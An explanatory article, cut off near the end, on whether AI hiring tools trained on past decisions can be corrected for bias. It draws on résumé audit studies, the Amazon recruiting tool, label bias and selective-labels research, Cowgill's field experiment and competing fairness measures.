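# Bias in AI Hiring Tools: Can Models Trained on Past Decisions Be Corrected?

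## Hiring tools and the claim that their bias can be removed

A hiring tool is software that scores, ranks, selects or rejects job applicants, or recommends that a person do so. The most common kind ranks résumés by comparing each one with a job posting or with the records of people the firm hired before. Other tools score an applicant's answers to a personality questionnaire or a reasoning test, and some now run the first interview and grade the replies. Many of these tools learn from past hiring decisions or from large bodies of human text. Both contain discrimination against protected groups, meaning people who share a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex, age or disability. Some economists, computer scientists and vendors nevertheless hold that this bias is easier to remove from software than from the people who used to sort applicants.

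Estimates of how many employers use AI in hiring vary with who runs the survey. SHRM, the American professional association for human resources, reports in *The State of AI in HR 2026* that 46% of organizations expect to use AI somewhere in HR this year. Companies that help people write résumés report higher figures. Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* describes a Resume Genius poll of 1,000 hiring managers, in which 79% said their companies used AI somewhere in hiring, though only 35% said it screened or ranked applications. HR Tech Feed's *1 in 3 Companies Anticipate AI Running Their Entire Hiring Process* summarizes an August 2025 Resume.org survey, which found that 57% of companies used AI to hire. Of those, 79% used it on résumés, 66% on assessments and 34% in interviews.

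Whether a person ever looks at rejected applications matters for bias. Often nobody does, if surveys are even roughly right. *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026), from the accountants' association WICPA, reports a survey in which 65% of hiring managers said AI rejects applicants before any human review. The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026) attributes the vast majority of rejections to AI filters.

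### How a hiring tool is built

A firm wants to know how well each applicant would do the job, but none of them has done it yet, so it usually relies on records of people it has dealt with before. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) goes through the construction of a hiring tool step by step. A person makes many of the choices before any computation begins.

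Building a hiring tool starts with a table in which each row is someone the firm hired or someone who applied. Some columns record what the application contained, and at least one records what happened afterwards. The choice of whose records to include matters because a firm that has rarely hired women has few rows showing how women do there.

Next the developer picks the label, which is the outcome the model will learn to predict. A manager may want good workers, but the data has no column for "good worker", so the developer has to choose something that was recorded. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a police department where some officers make many arrests and others build rapport with a neighbourhood. A model trained to predict arrests will favour applicants who resemble the first group, and the department will gradually fill up with them. Even for a cashier's job, the developer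 must choose between punctuality, total sales, how often customers return, and the share of days on which the register balances. Some labels, such as "was interviewed" and "was rated highly by a manager", record somebody's opinion instead of measuring work.

The developer then chooses the features, which are the facts about an applicant that the model may use, such as years of experience, a degree, or the words in a résumé. She can build new features from existing ones, and she can leave some out because the law prohibits them or the records are unreliable.

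A training procedure then searches for the formula f that turns an applicant's features x into a prediction f(x) with the smallest average error over the rows of the table. The developer doesn't choose which features count. A degree gets some weight if graduates did better in the past, and handedness gets none if left-handed and right-handed officers performed alike. The developer then tests the formula on a hold-out set, which is a batch of records kept out of the training, to make sure that it has captured a pattern and not the quirks of particular rows. This test compares predictions only with the label, so a model that very precisely predicts a prejudiced manager's ratings will pass.

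The model gives each applicant a score, f(x), and the employer chooses a cut-off, t. Applicants with f(x) ≥ t go forward, and the share of a group's applicants who go forward is that group's selection rate. Lowering t lets more people through from every group, but not necessarily in the same proportion, so two employers using the same model with different cut-offs can produce quite different disparities between groups.

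Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish between two things that people call "the algorithm". The screener is the finished formula that scores applicants. The trainer is the procedure that produced it, including all the human choices of data rows, label and features. Because the screener follows mechanically from the trainer, they argue that people should look for discrimination in the developers' choices, although those who worry that a black box could be doing anything usually have the screener in mind.

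### When the screener is a general language model

An employer can also skip the table and use a general language model, the kind of system that runs chatbots. Such a model is trained on an enormous amount of text to continue a passage plausibly, then trained further to follow instructions. If an employer gives it a job posting and a résumé and asks for a yes or a no, it will give one. Researchers test these models the same way. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) had each model judge 24,024 pairs of matched résumés, one presented as a Black applicant's and the other as a white applicant's. It measured the callback gap, which is the percentage of yes answers for white applicants minus the percentage for Black applicants. A parallel test used 48,048 pairs of men's and women's résumés.

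When a model is trained on an employer's own records, the employer or its vendor chooses the label it learns to predict and holds the training data, so both can be inspected. A general language model has no hiring label. Whatever standard it applies to candidates comes from its training text and its developer's later adjustments, and the employer has access to neither. The employer controls the instructions it gives the model and how the answers are used.

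This matters for how far the argument of Kleinberg and colleagues reaches. They wrote in early 2019 and limited their analysis to cases where the trainer, the screener and the data are all fixed objects in storage that somebody can examine. Their point about examining how a tool was made does not carry over easily to a language model that the employer rents from someone else. Their point about experimenting on the finished screener carries over very well. (The two kinds also mix. A vendor can train a language model further on an employer's records, or use it to convert résumés into numbers for a smaller fitted model to score.)

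### How biased human screening is

Any claim that software is easier to correct than people must rest on a measure of bias in human hiring decisions. The standard method is the correspondence experiment, in which researchers send employers matched applications that differ only in signs of group membership and count the replies.

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for jobs in sales, administrative support, clerical work and customer service in Boston and Chicago between July 2001 and May 2002. They made fictitious résumés by altering real ones from job-search websites and sorted them into stronger and weaker groups. From Massachusetts birth certificates for 1974 to 1979, they chose names that were far more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in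 public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names that people did not associate with the intended group. They typically sent four résumés to each advertisement, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave one résumé in each pair a Black-sounding name.

Employers called back 9.65% of the 2,435 résumés with white-sounding names and 6.45% of the 2,435 with Black-sounding names, a ratio of 1.50. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate by as much as eight more years of experience. Better credentials did not close the gap. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names, an increase that chance could easily produce. Employers that advertised themselves as equal opportunity employers treated Black applicants no better than other employers did.

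The two economists acknowledge several weaknesses in their study. It measured callbacks, not job offers. A name only suggests race, some employers may not notice it, and many Black Americans do not have such distinctive names. Because the study used newspaper advertisements, it also missed jobs that people find through acquaintances. Another limitation, which matters for the comparison with software, is that the study could not show which particular employers were discriminating, because it sent at most four résumés per advertisement and 83% of the advertisements produced no callback for anyone.

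Kline, Rose and Walters designed their experiment in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022) around that problem. They picked 108 very large companies and applied to up to 125 entry-level jobs at each, all in different counties. They planned to send each job four pairs of applications, with a distinctively Black name on one application in each pair and a distinctively white name on the other. They began in 2019, stopped for some months because of the pandemic, and sent 83,643 applications in total. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 points, or 9% of the rate for Black names. Some secondary accounts give the gap as 1.6 points, but the paper reports that figure for other quantities, including one estimate of how much the gap varies between companies.

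Applicants with Black-sounding names received callbacks at 67% of the white rate in the first experiment and 92% in the second. Twenty years of progress may explain part of the difference, but Kline and colleagues offer other explanations. Very large firms may discriminate less than others. Their fictitious applicants also received callbacks nearly three times as often as those of 2001, and a similar percentage-point gap is a smaller relative difference when callback rates are higher. Kline and colleagues also cite a review of recent American experiments in which white applicants typically received 36% more callbacks than Black applicants.

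Companies also varied widely around these averages. The racial gap had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across companies, nearly as large as the gap itself, and the worst fifth of companies accounted for almost half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues could identify 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants and expected no more than about one to be a mistake. There was no average gap between men and women, but that gap varied more across companies than the racial gap did, because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Judging a hiring tool by a single average could miss such differences.

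The later experiment may not provide a purely human baseline. The applications went in through company websites, and 83 of the 108 companies used an outside provider's platform, which often includes automated screening. The 2.1-point gap therefore reflects the whole process, including any automated screening. The gap varied little between platforms (a standard deviation of 0.6 points, which works out to about a tenth of the variance between companies), and Kline and colleagues conclude that screening algorithms are unlikely to explain why some firms discriminate more than others. Their comparison can't show whether the software raised or lowered the gap by a similar amount everywhere.

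### Reproduction at scale

If employers treat applicants this way, a model trained on their decisions has discrimination to learn from, and critics of hiring tools start with this problem. Suppose a model is trained to predict which applicants were interviewed. If a recruiter called Emily more readily than Lakisha, the training data includes that preference, and the model will rely on whatever features best reproduce it. Kleinberg and colleagues, who mostly defend algorithms, accept without argument that past bias ends up "baked into the algorithm itself". In a conference talk, *Discrimination by Algorithm and People*, one of them, the economist Mullainathan (2019), compared the problem to automating the calling of strikes in baseball. A programmer can specify the rectangle that the ball has to cross, or train a model on umpires' past calls and reproduce their errors too.

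A prejudiced recruiter affects only the applicants she reviews, but a hiring tool applies one formula to every applicant of every client, so its bias can reach more people. The companies in the 2022 experiment differed so much in their treatment of Black applicants that someone ignored by one had a fair chance of better treatment at the next. Economists since Gary Becker have argued that job seekers reduce the effects of discrimination by seeking out less prejudiced employers. If those companies all bought the same screening tool, applicants would lose that option. A score also looks more impartial than a recruiter's hunch, so a rejected applicant may not think to question it.

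This position is a claim about what happens by default, and it allows that correction may be possible. Its proponents are pessimistic because they think no unbiased record exists to train on instead, since every employer's history comes out of the same unequal society.

### The argument for correction

The best-known statement of the opposite view is a newspaper column, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (Mullainathan, 2019). It compares the résumé experiment with a study of health-care software that Mullainathan published with three colleagues fifteen years later. Health systems used the software to pick out the sickest patients for extra help, and it had affected roughly 100 million people in the United States. Black patients got lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. Removing this distortion would more than double the number of Black patients who received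 the extra help.

The cause was the choice of label. The developers wanted to predict sickness but used health-care spending as the label because spending data were easy to get. American society spends less on Black patients than on white patients who are equally sick. This is label bias, a systematic gap between the label and the quality it is meant to measure that differs by group. The model was fitted correctly. As Mullainathan showed in his talk, the scores predicted costs equally well for both races, so no test against the label would have revealed the problem.

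He draws two contrasts. The first is in how much work it takes to detect bias. The résumé experiment, which he likens to a covert operation, took months of faxing and waiting before it produced a single data point. To test the health-care software, he and his colleagues sat at a computer and did the equivalent of asking "what would you do with this patient?" hundreds of thousands of times. Hiring tools are also easier to test. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* had each language model judge about ten times as many résumés as Bertrand and Mullainathan sent over most of a year.

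The two cases also differ in how easily the bias could be corrected. After discrimination was found among hiring managers, nobody knew which firm was at fault or what to do about it, and training people to notice their implicit bias has had at best a modest effect. With the software, the researchers built a corrected prototype. They also wrote to the manufacturer, which confirmed the problem on 3.7 million patients and worked out a correction. According to the figures in the talk, this correction cut by 84% the excess of chronic illness among Black patients relative to white patients with the same scores.

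Kleinberg and colleagues give reasons to think this wasn't luck. A recruiter who says she looks for good workers can mean almost anything by it, and decades of psychology suggest that she may not know herself why she chose one candidate over another. A training algorithm, however, cannot run until someone has specified a label, the outcome it will learn to predict, and a court can examine that choice. If a firm says it chose punctuality as the label because it values punctuality, a plaintiff's lawyer can check the claim against years of the firm's own performance reviews and promotions.

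Unlike a recruiter, a screener can be tested by changing one feature of an application, leaving the rest alone, and running it again to see whether the result changes. With the training data, one can also break a disparity down by source. Kleinberg and colleagues show that any discrimination the algorithm introduces comes from the choice of label, features, or training procedure, and that the remaining disparity reflects differences between the groups that arose before anyone applied. An outsider can even repeat the training. If she gets a noticeably more accurate screener from the same materials, the firm has to explain why its own is less accurate.

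A manager who discriminates puts some weaker candidates ahead of stronger ones, so an employer who stops discriminating should make better hires. The evidence here comes from bail, where Mullainathan and others simulated an algorithm's decisions on New York data. The algorithm could have kept crime at the existing level with about 40% fewer people in jail, and the gain stayed about the same when the researchers required equal release rates for all races. These results are simulated, and a judge's task of predicting flight or crime is much narrower than an employer's. Still, they give reason to doubt that fairness always reduces accuracy.

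Defenders of the claim are comparing hiring tools with the existing hiring process, and they are entitled to insist on that comparison. Mullainathan pointed out that when Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool that had turned out to be sexist, the hiring process that had produced the bias remained in place.

It is less clear how well the health-care case transfers to hiring. Doctors can measure every patient's sickness separately from what it costs. An employer sees the performance of only the people it hired, often through a manager's rating. The health-care researchers were also able to examine the inside of a commercial algorithm, which Mullainathan himself calls very rare, and its manufacturer wanted to fix the problem. A rejected applicant normally has neither advantage. Mullainathan co-wrote the résumé experiment, the health-care study and the legal paper, so they are less independent as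 evidence than they might seem.

Human bias in hiring is also somewhat more fixable than the column suggests. Kline and colleagues found much smaller racial gaps at companies where callbacks came from a few central phone numbers. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that an employer may be able to reduce discrimination by changing who handles applications, even if nobody's views change.

Mullainathan writes that algorithms can reduce discrimination if there is "proper regulation", which the United States did not have. He wanted firms to store the data they use to build and test their tools, and a well-funded agency with trained auditors to examine it. Kleinberg and colleagues add that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Repairing an algorithm also does not remove the inequality in schooling, wealth and health among applicants.

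### Four premises

A correction is any change to data, model, scores, instructions or internal activity meant to reduce bias. The argument that bias can be removed holds in hiring only if four things are all true. Another example of a biased tool would not refute any of them, since everyone in the dispute agrees that uncorrected tools can discriminate.

1. Developers can find the source of the bias. In the health-care software it was a single label. Evidence against this premise would be a developer with full access to the data and the model who looked and could not say where the disparity came from. It would also count if a developer removed one source and the disparity came back through proxies, features that are not group membership but reveal it, such as a women's college. General language models put the most strain on this premise, because nobody chose a hiring label for them and the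 training text is too large to read.

2. People can define "unbiased" and measure it. Passing the same share of each group, predicting equally well for each group, and giving the same answer to matched résumés all sound like fairness, and they are different tests. A proof that no tool can pass all of them at once would be a problem for anyone who promises a tool that is simply unbiased. So would a practical obstacle: employers who don't know their applicants' race or disability, or who have too few applicants from a group to tell a real gap from noise.

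3. Developers can remove the bias at an acceptable cost and within the law. Experiments bear on the cost. It would count against the premise if corrected tools predicted much worse, or if a gain for one protected group came out of another's chances. The legal difficulty is peculiar to this field. American law forbids disparate treatment, which is treating a person differently because of a protected trait, and it also forbids disparate impact, a neutral practice that burdens a protected group without sufficient job-related justification. A developer who cures disparate impact by adjusting scores for race or sex may commit disparate treatment in doing so. Good statistics are no defence: as Kleinberg and colleagues explain, an employer may not penalize women even with convincing figures that women leave the workforce more often.

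4. Outsiders can check the result, and it lasts in use. Audits that miss a bias known to be there would count against this, as would firms that refuse to hand over their records, or gaps that reopen when the applicants, the jobs or the version of the model change. Recruiters can undo a correction too, by following the tool's advice for some applicants and ignoring it for others. Kleinberg and colleagues see an advantage even here, because a log of overrides would reveal exactly where a person departed from the score, provided that someone makes the employer keep one.

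## How past bias enters a model, and the case of Amazon

To correct a hiring tool, a developer first has to find out where its bias comes from. In the health-care software, it came from one badly chosen label, which researchers could identify because they had a separate record of how sick the patients were. Engineers at Amazon had a harder time with what became the best-known biased hiring tool. They had access to the model and the data, and they found words the model was penalizing and corrected that, but they couldn't promise that the bias was gone.

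### Amazon's recruiting tool

Dastin (2018) first reported the story for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*. His account relies on five anonymous sources familiar with the project and contains no measurement of how large the bias was.

Amazon had been building the tool since 2014, with a team at its engineering hub in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people. The company was about to hire heavily, more than tripling its headcount in the three years after June 2015. It wanted software that could crawl the web for promising candidates and rate each one from one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products on its site. One insider said the goal was to feed in 100 résumés and hire the top five candidates.

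The team created 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them to recognize about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The training data were résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men. The models came to give little weight to skills IT applicants shared, such as writing various kinds of code. They favoured candidates who used verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

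By 2015 Amazon had realized that the tool was not treating men and women alike for software and other technical jobs. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", for instance in the name of a chess club. It also gave lower scores to graduates of two women's colleges, which Dastin's sources did not name. The engineers edited the models to make them neutral to these terms, but the sources said the models might still sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. If being a woman was correlated with a worse outcome in the training data, thousands of other terms, such as the names of sports and sororities or certain verbs, carry some of the same information, and training will shift weight onto them.

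Retellings often go further than this. Goodman (2018), in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, writes that Amazon stopped once it was clear that the programmers' efforts would not fix the problem. Dastin's sources say only that nobody could rule out the disparity returning after the edits. They also say the tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of positions and that its results were almost random. Executives lost hope, and Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. So the case is weak evidence about whether engineers could have corrected a tool that otherwise worked, because Amazon had other reasons to stop.

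Accounts differ on how Amazon used the tool. The insiders said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied solely on them. In an early version of the story, published by Arab News as *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), the company declined to comment on the tool and said it was committed to diversity. A later version adds Amazon's statement that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". Amazon did not elaborate or dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations, so how much the accounts differ depends largely on what it meant by "evaluate".

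Amazon kept pursuing the idea. One insider told Dastin that the company still used a much weaker version of the tool for chores such as removing duplicate profiles, and another said that a new team in Edinburgh was trying again with a focus on diversity. *Why Is Amazon Encouraging Recruiters to Resign* (2022), in the recruiting trade publication ERE, described a leaked memo about Automated Applicant Evaluation, a system Amazon had begun developing years earlier.

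Dastin does not say what label Amazon used. The models looked for patterns in old résumés, but they could have been predicting who got an interview, who got hired or who did well afterwards, or measuring how closely applicants resembled earlier candidates. Without knowing which, an outsider can't tell where the penalties came from.

### Biased labels and lopsided samples

A trained model can pick up bias in four ways: from a label that is unfair to one group, a sample that represents a group badly, job-relevant features that the data leave out, and outcomes that the firm sees only for people it hired. Each requires a different repair, so it matters which one caused the bias.

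Most people who discuss Amazon seem to have label bias in mind. Suppose the label was "was hired", and Amazon's recruiters had passed over some women who were good engineers. They would then have rejected résumés containing the word "women's" more often than otherwise similar ones. A model that marked those résumés down would have predicted the label correctly but underrated the women's ability as engineers.

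Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, calculate how much of such a bias a model inherits. In the simplest case, past evaluators favoured men by a fixed number of points, whatever else was in the application. The bias this adds to the model equals that number multiplied by how strongly the features reveal an applicant's sex. If evaluators favoured men by ten points, the model does so by the full ten if the features reveal sex completely, and by none if they carry no information about it. Amazon's 50,000 terms must have revealed a good deal about applicants' sex.

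Finding label bias is harder than describing it. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, write the recorded label as Ỹ = Y\* + ΔY, where Y\* is the quality the employer cares about and ΔY is the error in measuring it. The gap between two groups' average predictions then has three parts:

gap in predictions = gap in Y\* + gap in ΔY + gap in estimation error

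Suppose a model predicts an average performance rating of 70 for men and 62 for women. The 8-point gap might consist of 2 points of real difference in performance, 5 points that managers took off women's ratings, and 1 point of error from fitting the model to too few women. Better labels and more data would then remove 6 of the 8 points. But the firm has recorded only the managers' ratings, Ỹ. The 7 points that come from performance and ratings together could be all real difference or all prejudice, and no analysis of the ratings alone can separate the two. The developer needs a second measure of quality without the same bias, as the health-care researchers had.

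The other popular explanation is that Amazon's tool preferred men because its sample was unrepresentative, with most résumés coming from men. Goodman writes that software told to find résumés resembling those of a mostly male workforce is virtually certain to reproduce that workforce. This is true of a tool that scores resemblance, but not necessarily of one that predicts who gets hired. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply and the firm hires one in ten of each. Nine tenths of the hires are men, but women are as likely to be hired as men, so the hiring decisions give a model trained on them no basis for penalizing the word "women's". A tool that compares each résumé with the typical successful one would still penalize the word, because it rarely appears in successful résumés.

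A small sample makes a model's estimates for the smaller group unreliable. If 20 résumés mention a certain women's college, and the firm hires one applicant in ten regardless of college, there is a 12% chance (0.9 to the power of 20) that it hires none of the 20. A model can then wrongly learn that the college predicts rejection. If Amazon divided its records among its 500 models, such errors were more likely, which would fit the insiders' description of nearly random results. But by chance the models should also have favored some terms associated with women, and the insiders mention only penalties. A developer can test for this kind of error by adding records and seeing whether the penalty shrinks.

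### Features the data leave out

Isley and colleagues suggest an alternative to the usual explanation for what happened at Amazon, which is that the company's past decisions were biased. They point out that a model can learn to penalize the word "women's" even from fair labels, if the data omit something that matters for the job and is more common among one sex.

Suppose that half the men who apply, and a quarter of the women, have run large computer systems. This experience adds 20 points to how well someone does the job, but the data do not record it. Men will then do 5 points better on average. If the word "women's" is the model's only clue to an applicant's sex and every woman's résumé contains it, the word gets a weight of −5. The predictions are correct on average but too low for a woman who has run large systems, because she gets the deduction and no credit for her experience.

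For a model that adds up weighted features, Isley and colleagues give a formula for the bias that a correspondence experiment would detect:

bias = s₁α₁ + s₂α₂ + … + sₚαₚ

Each α is the weight on one feature, and each s is the average change in that feature when researchers replace the female version of an application with the male version. In the example, the swap removes one "women's" (s = −1), the weight is −5, and the male version scores 5 points higher. The experiment would correctly report that the model treats matched men and women differently, though nobody who produced the labels had discriminated. (Isley and colleagues saw the same effect in models of graduate admissions, where it worked against men.)

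They concede that in practice label bias and missing features often cause problems that look alike. But label bias requires a better label and a missing feature has to be added, and neither remedy fixes the other problem. Amazon's engineers in effect deleted the word "women's", which addresses neither.

This is a problem for the premise that developers can find the source of the bias. Amazon's engineers could identify words that lowered a score, which is more than anyone can do with a recruiter's judgement. But identifying those words does not explain why they predicted the label. To find that out, a developer has to collect information that the data lack, such as an independent measure of performance or a fuller account of what applicants can do. Developers can often do this, but nothing in Dastin's account suggests that Amazon tried.

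### Outcomes known only for the people a firm hired

A firm that wants to avoid copying its recruiters' decisions can train a model on how well its hires performed. But it has no such data for the people it rejected, which computer scientists call the selective labels problem. If a recruiter turned away nearly everyone from a certain college, the firm has little idea how that college's graduates would have done.

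In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2021) argue that ordinary hiring models make this worse. Such models are designed to select candidates from groups with proven track records, and never to select from a less proven group in order to learn about it. Their own résumé screener raises a candidate's score for upside potential, which is how good the candidate might turn out to be given how little the firm knows.

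Another way round the problem is to follow all the applicants, wherever they go. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a field experiment with recorded interviews, tracked applicants' later outcomes in the labour market and found that an AI assessment predicted their employment much better than human recruiters did. But later employment depends partly on other employers' decisions, so this label may contain their prejudices.

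Rambachan and Roth (2019) show in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that selective labels can help the group recruiters disliked, rather than hurt it as one would expect. The more a recruiter discriminates against a group, the more a model trained on performance after hiring may favour that group. They call this bias reversal.

Suppose that skill is spread evenly from 0 to 100 among both male and female applicants. A recruiter can judge skill accurately, but the firm's files record only each applicant's sex and, for those hired, how well they performed. The recruiter hires men whose skill is above 60 and women whose skill is above 70, so hired men average 80 and hired women average 85. A model trained on performance after hiring will score women higher, because the women who were hired performed better. A model trained on the hiring decisions will score men higher, because the firm hired 40% of the men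 and 30% of the women.

A developer might also keep everyone in the table and enter zero for the performance of people the firm rejected. The averages are then 0.4 × 80 = 32 for men and 0.3 × 85 = 25.5 for women, so the model again scores men higher.

| What the model predicts | Men | Women | Group preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance, among people hired | 80 | 85 | Women |
| Whether the firm hired the person | 40% | 30% | Men |
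| Performance, with zero for people rejected | 32 | 25.5 | Men |

The recruiter's prejudice is the same in all three rows. In the first, it affects only who is in the table, and in the other two, it affects the label.

Rambachan and Roth prove this in general. Let X stand for what the firm records about an applicant, U for what the recruiter notices but nobody records, and Y for productivity. R is 1 for members of the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else. The recruiter hires when

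E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c + τR

that is, when the productivity she expects, given everything she can see, reaches a bar c, which she raises by τ for the disadvantaged group. A model trained on the people she hired estimates E[Y | X, R, hired]. Raising τ removes the weakest people from the disadvantaged group's hires, so the average of those who remain can only rise or stay the same. The other group's average does not change.

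The theorem doesn't mean that the model is accurate. In the example, applicants of both sexes actually average 50, but the model overestimates men by 30 points and women by 35. The larger error favors women, so a man whom the model turned away would have a fair complaint.

Rambachan and Roth also ran a simulation on New York City's stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013, covering more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches. Bias has the opposite effect on the sample here, because an officer who is prejudiced against Black pedestrians searches more of them, on weaker grounds, and so finds contraband less often. They dropped some of the real searches from the data to imitate more or less prejudiced police. As the simulated prejudice grew, a model trained to predict contraband put fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half, while a model trained to predict the search itself put more of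 them in that half.

It is unclear how often bias reversal occurs in real hiring, since it requires several conditions at once. The recruiter has to know something useful that the files omit. If the files in the example had recorded skill exactly, the model's predictions would have been correct for everyone, and the recruiter's prejudice would have made no difference. The measure of performance also has to be fair. If managers take more than 5 points off women's ratings, hired women average less than 80 and the model again favors men. The proof also assumes unlimited data, but a firm that discriminates heavily will have few women's records to train the model on.

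Bias reversal still occurs when group membership is hidden from the model, as long as other features reveal it completely. If they reveal it only partly, Rambachan and Roth show that the model can either reverse past bias or reproduce it.

The result gives weak evidence about how Amazon trained its models. If the company had used a fair measure of performance, and its recruiters had held women to a higher standard, the models should have scored the word "women's" higher than they would have under fair hiring. Instead they penalized it, which fits more easily with a label such as "was hired", or with scoring by resemblance, than with performance on the job. This isn't proof, since biased ratings or a missing feature could outweigh the reversal.

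### A model trained on human decisions, tested against humans

An employer deciding whether to buy a hiring tool wants to know how the tool compares with its own recruiters. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, made this comparison in a field experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers.

The company had trained a model on several hundred thousand applications from the previous four years. It used more than a million features, many of them counts of words in the résumés. The label was 1 if the applicant got a job offer and 0 if the applicant failed the interview or a recruiter rejected the résumé without one. This is much like the last row of the table above, where the model inherits the recruiter's bias. The developers did nothing to correct for it.

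Over roughly a year, the model scored about 40,000 applicants and picked out around 800 with at least a 10% chance of an offer. Half of these, chosen at random, got an interview automatically, and the other half went through the usual human screening. Neither the interviewers nor the candidates knew about the experiment.

Human screeners gave interviews to about half of the model's picks in the group they controlled. In the other group, where interviews were automatic, the share was about 30 percentage points higher, and the remaining 20% or so withdrew. Recruiters would have rejected the extra 30%, most often for lack of qualifications. Cowgill could not identify these candidates individually, so he divided the difference in offers between the two groups by the difference in interviews, which gave a pass rate of 37%.

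These candidates were 14% more likely to pass the interview and get an offer than candidates whom both the model and the recruiters liked. They were also 18% more likely to accept. Once at work, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. Cowgill measured productivity by lines of code added and deleted, a crude measure, though colleagues reviewed the code and the firm did not reward people for its length. He reports that the model increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges, and people without referrals or experience.

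Cowgill argues that a model trained on biased decisions can do this because recruiters are inconsistent as well as biased. Decisions vary with a recruiter's mood and with who reads the file, so recruiters sometimes interview people they would normally reject, and the records include how those people did.

Suppose a recruiter repeatedly chooses between interviewing a conventional candidate, who has a 30% chance of passing, and an unconventional one, who has a 60% chance. She prefers conventional candidates but is inconsistent, and chooses the unconventional one in 40% of cases. In the records, 0.4 × 60% = 24% of the unconventional candidates got an offer, compared with 0.6 × 30% = 18% of the conventional ones. A model trained on offers will choose the unconventional candidate every time.

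If the recruiter were more consistent and chose the unconventional candidate only 20% of the time, the figures would become 12% and 24%, and the model would never choose that candidate. This is worse than leaving the recruiter in charge, because she would still let a few unconventional candidates through. With these pass rates, the model's choice switches at the point where she chooses the unconventional candidate one time in three.

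Even on the favourable side of that line, the model in the example rates the unconventional candidate only a third better, when she is twice as good. Cowgill concludes that training of this kind can reduce bias but will almost never eliminate it. If interviewers also undervalue unconventional candidates' performance by enough, no amount of inconsistency in choosing whom to interview will help. He also warns developers that a close fit to past decisions may be a sign that the model has copied the recruiters' prejudices, because a model fits best when those decisions were consistent.

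Rambachan and Roth's bias reversal requires recruiters to notice something useful that the files omit, whereas Cowgill's model treats whatever recruiters respond to outside the files as pure noise. The evidence from this company favours Cowgill's assumption. When recruiters rated the model's picks from 1 to 5, their ratings had some power to predict who would pass the interview, but none once Cowgill took the model's score into account. The recruiters also readily deferred to the model, agreeing with 60% of its choices when they judged the candidates blind and 85% when they knew what it had recommended.

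The experiment is strong evidence about one job at one firm, but the draft is unfinished. Some comparisons still have an "X" where the number should be, and the sections on differences between groups and on the role of noise are blank. Cowgill (2023) still listed the study as a working paper on his CV. He also suspects that his mechanism may be weakest for the biases most central to discrimination law. Recruiters may judge college majors and grades erratically enough for a model to learn to judge them better, but bias over race or gender may be too consistent for a model to correct.

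Cowgill's results affect how the Amazon story can be interpreted. A model can put a negative weight on a feature and still help people who have it, if recruiters were penalizing them more heavily. In the model he studied, the weights often had the opposite sign from the model's actual effect on applicants' chances. The penalty on the word "women's" shows that Amazon's tool treated some women unfairly. But Dastin's sources don't compare the tool with Amazon's recruiters, so it's unknown whether those women would have done better with the recruiters.

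## What counts as an unbiased result

Amazon's engineers could not promise that their tool had become fair to women, and the Reuters account does not describe how they would have measured whether it had. Researchers, regulators and employers use several measures of bias, and a tool can do well on one and badly on another. This complicates the second premise of the argument for correction, that people can define "unbiased" and measure it.

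Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, A and B, and 50 of the applicants in A are qualified but only 20 in B. Assume for now that whether someone is qualified is a fact that can be checked. A perfect selector would pass those 50 people from A and 20 from B, and nobody else. Whether that result is biased depends on how bias is measured.

### Five measures

In the formulas below, P(selected | A) is group A's selection rate, and P(selected | qualified, A) is the rate among its qualified applicants.

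The simplest standard is equal selection rates:

P(selected | A) = P(selected | B)

The perfect selector fails this measure because it selects 50% of group A and 20% of group B. An employer with 70 places at the next stage could equalize the rates by taking 35 people from each group, but it would reject 15 qualified people in A and accept 15 unqualified people in B. Those who favour the measure think groups should share opportunities in proportion to how many of them apply, or they doubt the groups differ in ability. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to employment but not to her own subject, software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Psychologists who design selection tests disagree with her about employment. Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, note that the American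 Psychological Association's principles for such tests explicitly reject the view that fairness requires equal outcomes.

The impact ratio shows how far a tool is from equal selection rates. It divides a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, which here is A:

impact ratio for B = P(selected | B) / P(selected | A)

The perfect selector has an impact ratio of 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.4. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. The employer with 70 places could satisfy the rule by taking 38 people from A and 32 from B, a ratio of 0.84, but would then turn away 12 qualified people from A. The ratio reflects the idea behind disparate impact, that very unequal results need a justification whatever the employer intended.

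Many people would say that only qualified applicants have a claim to be selected. This leads to equal true-positive rates:

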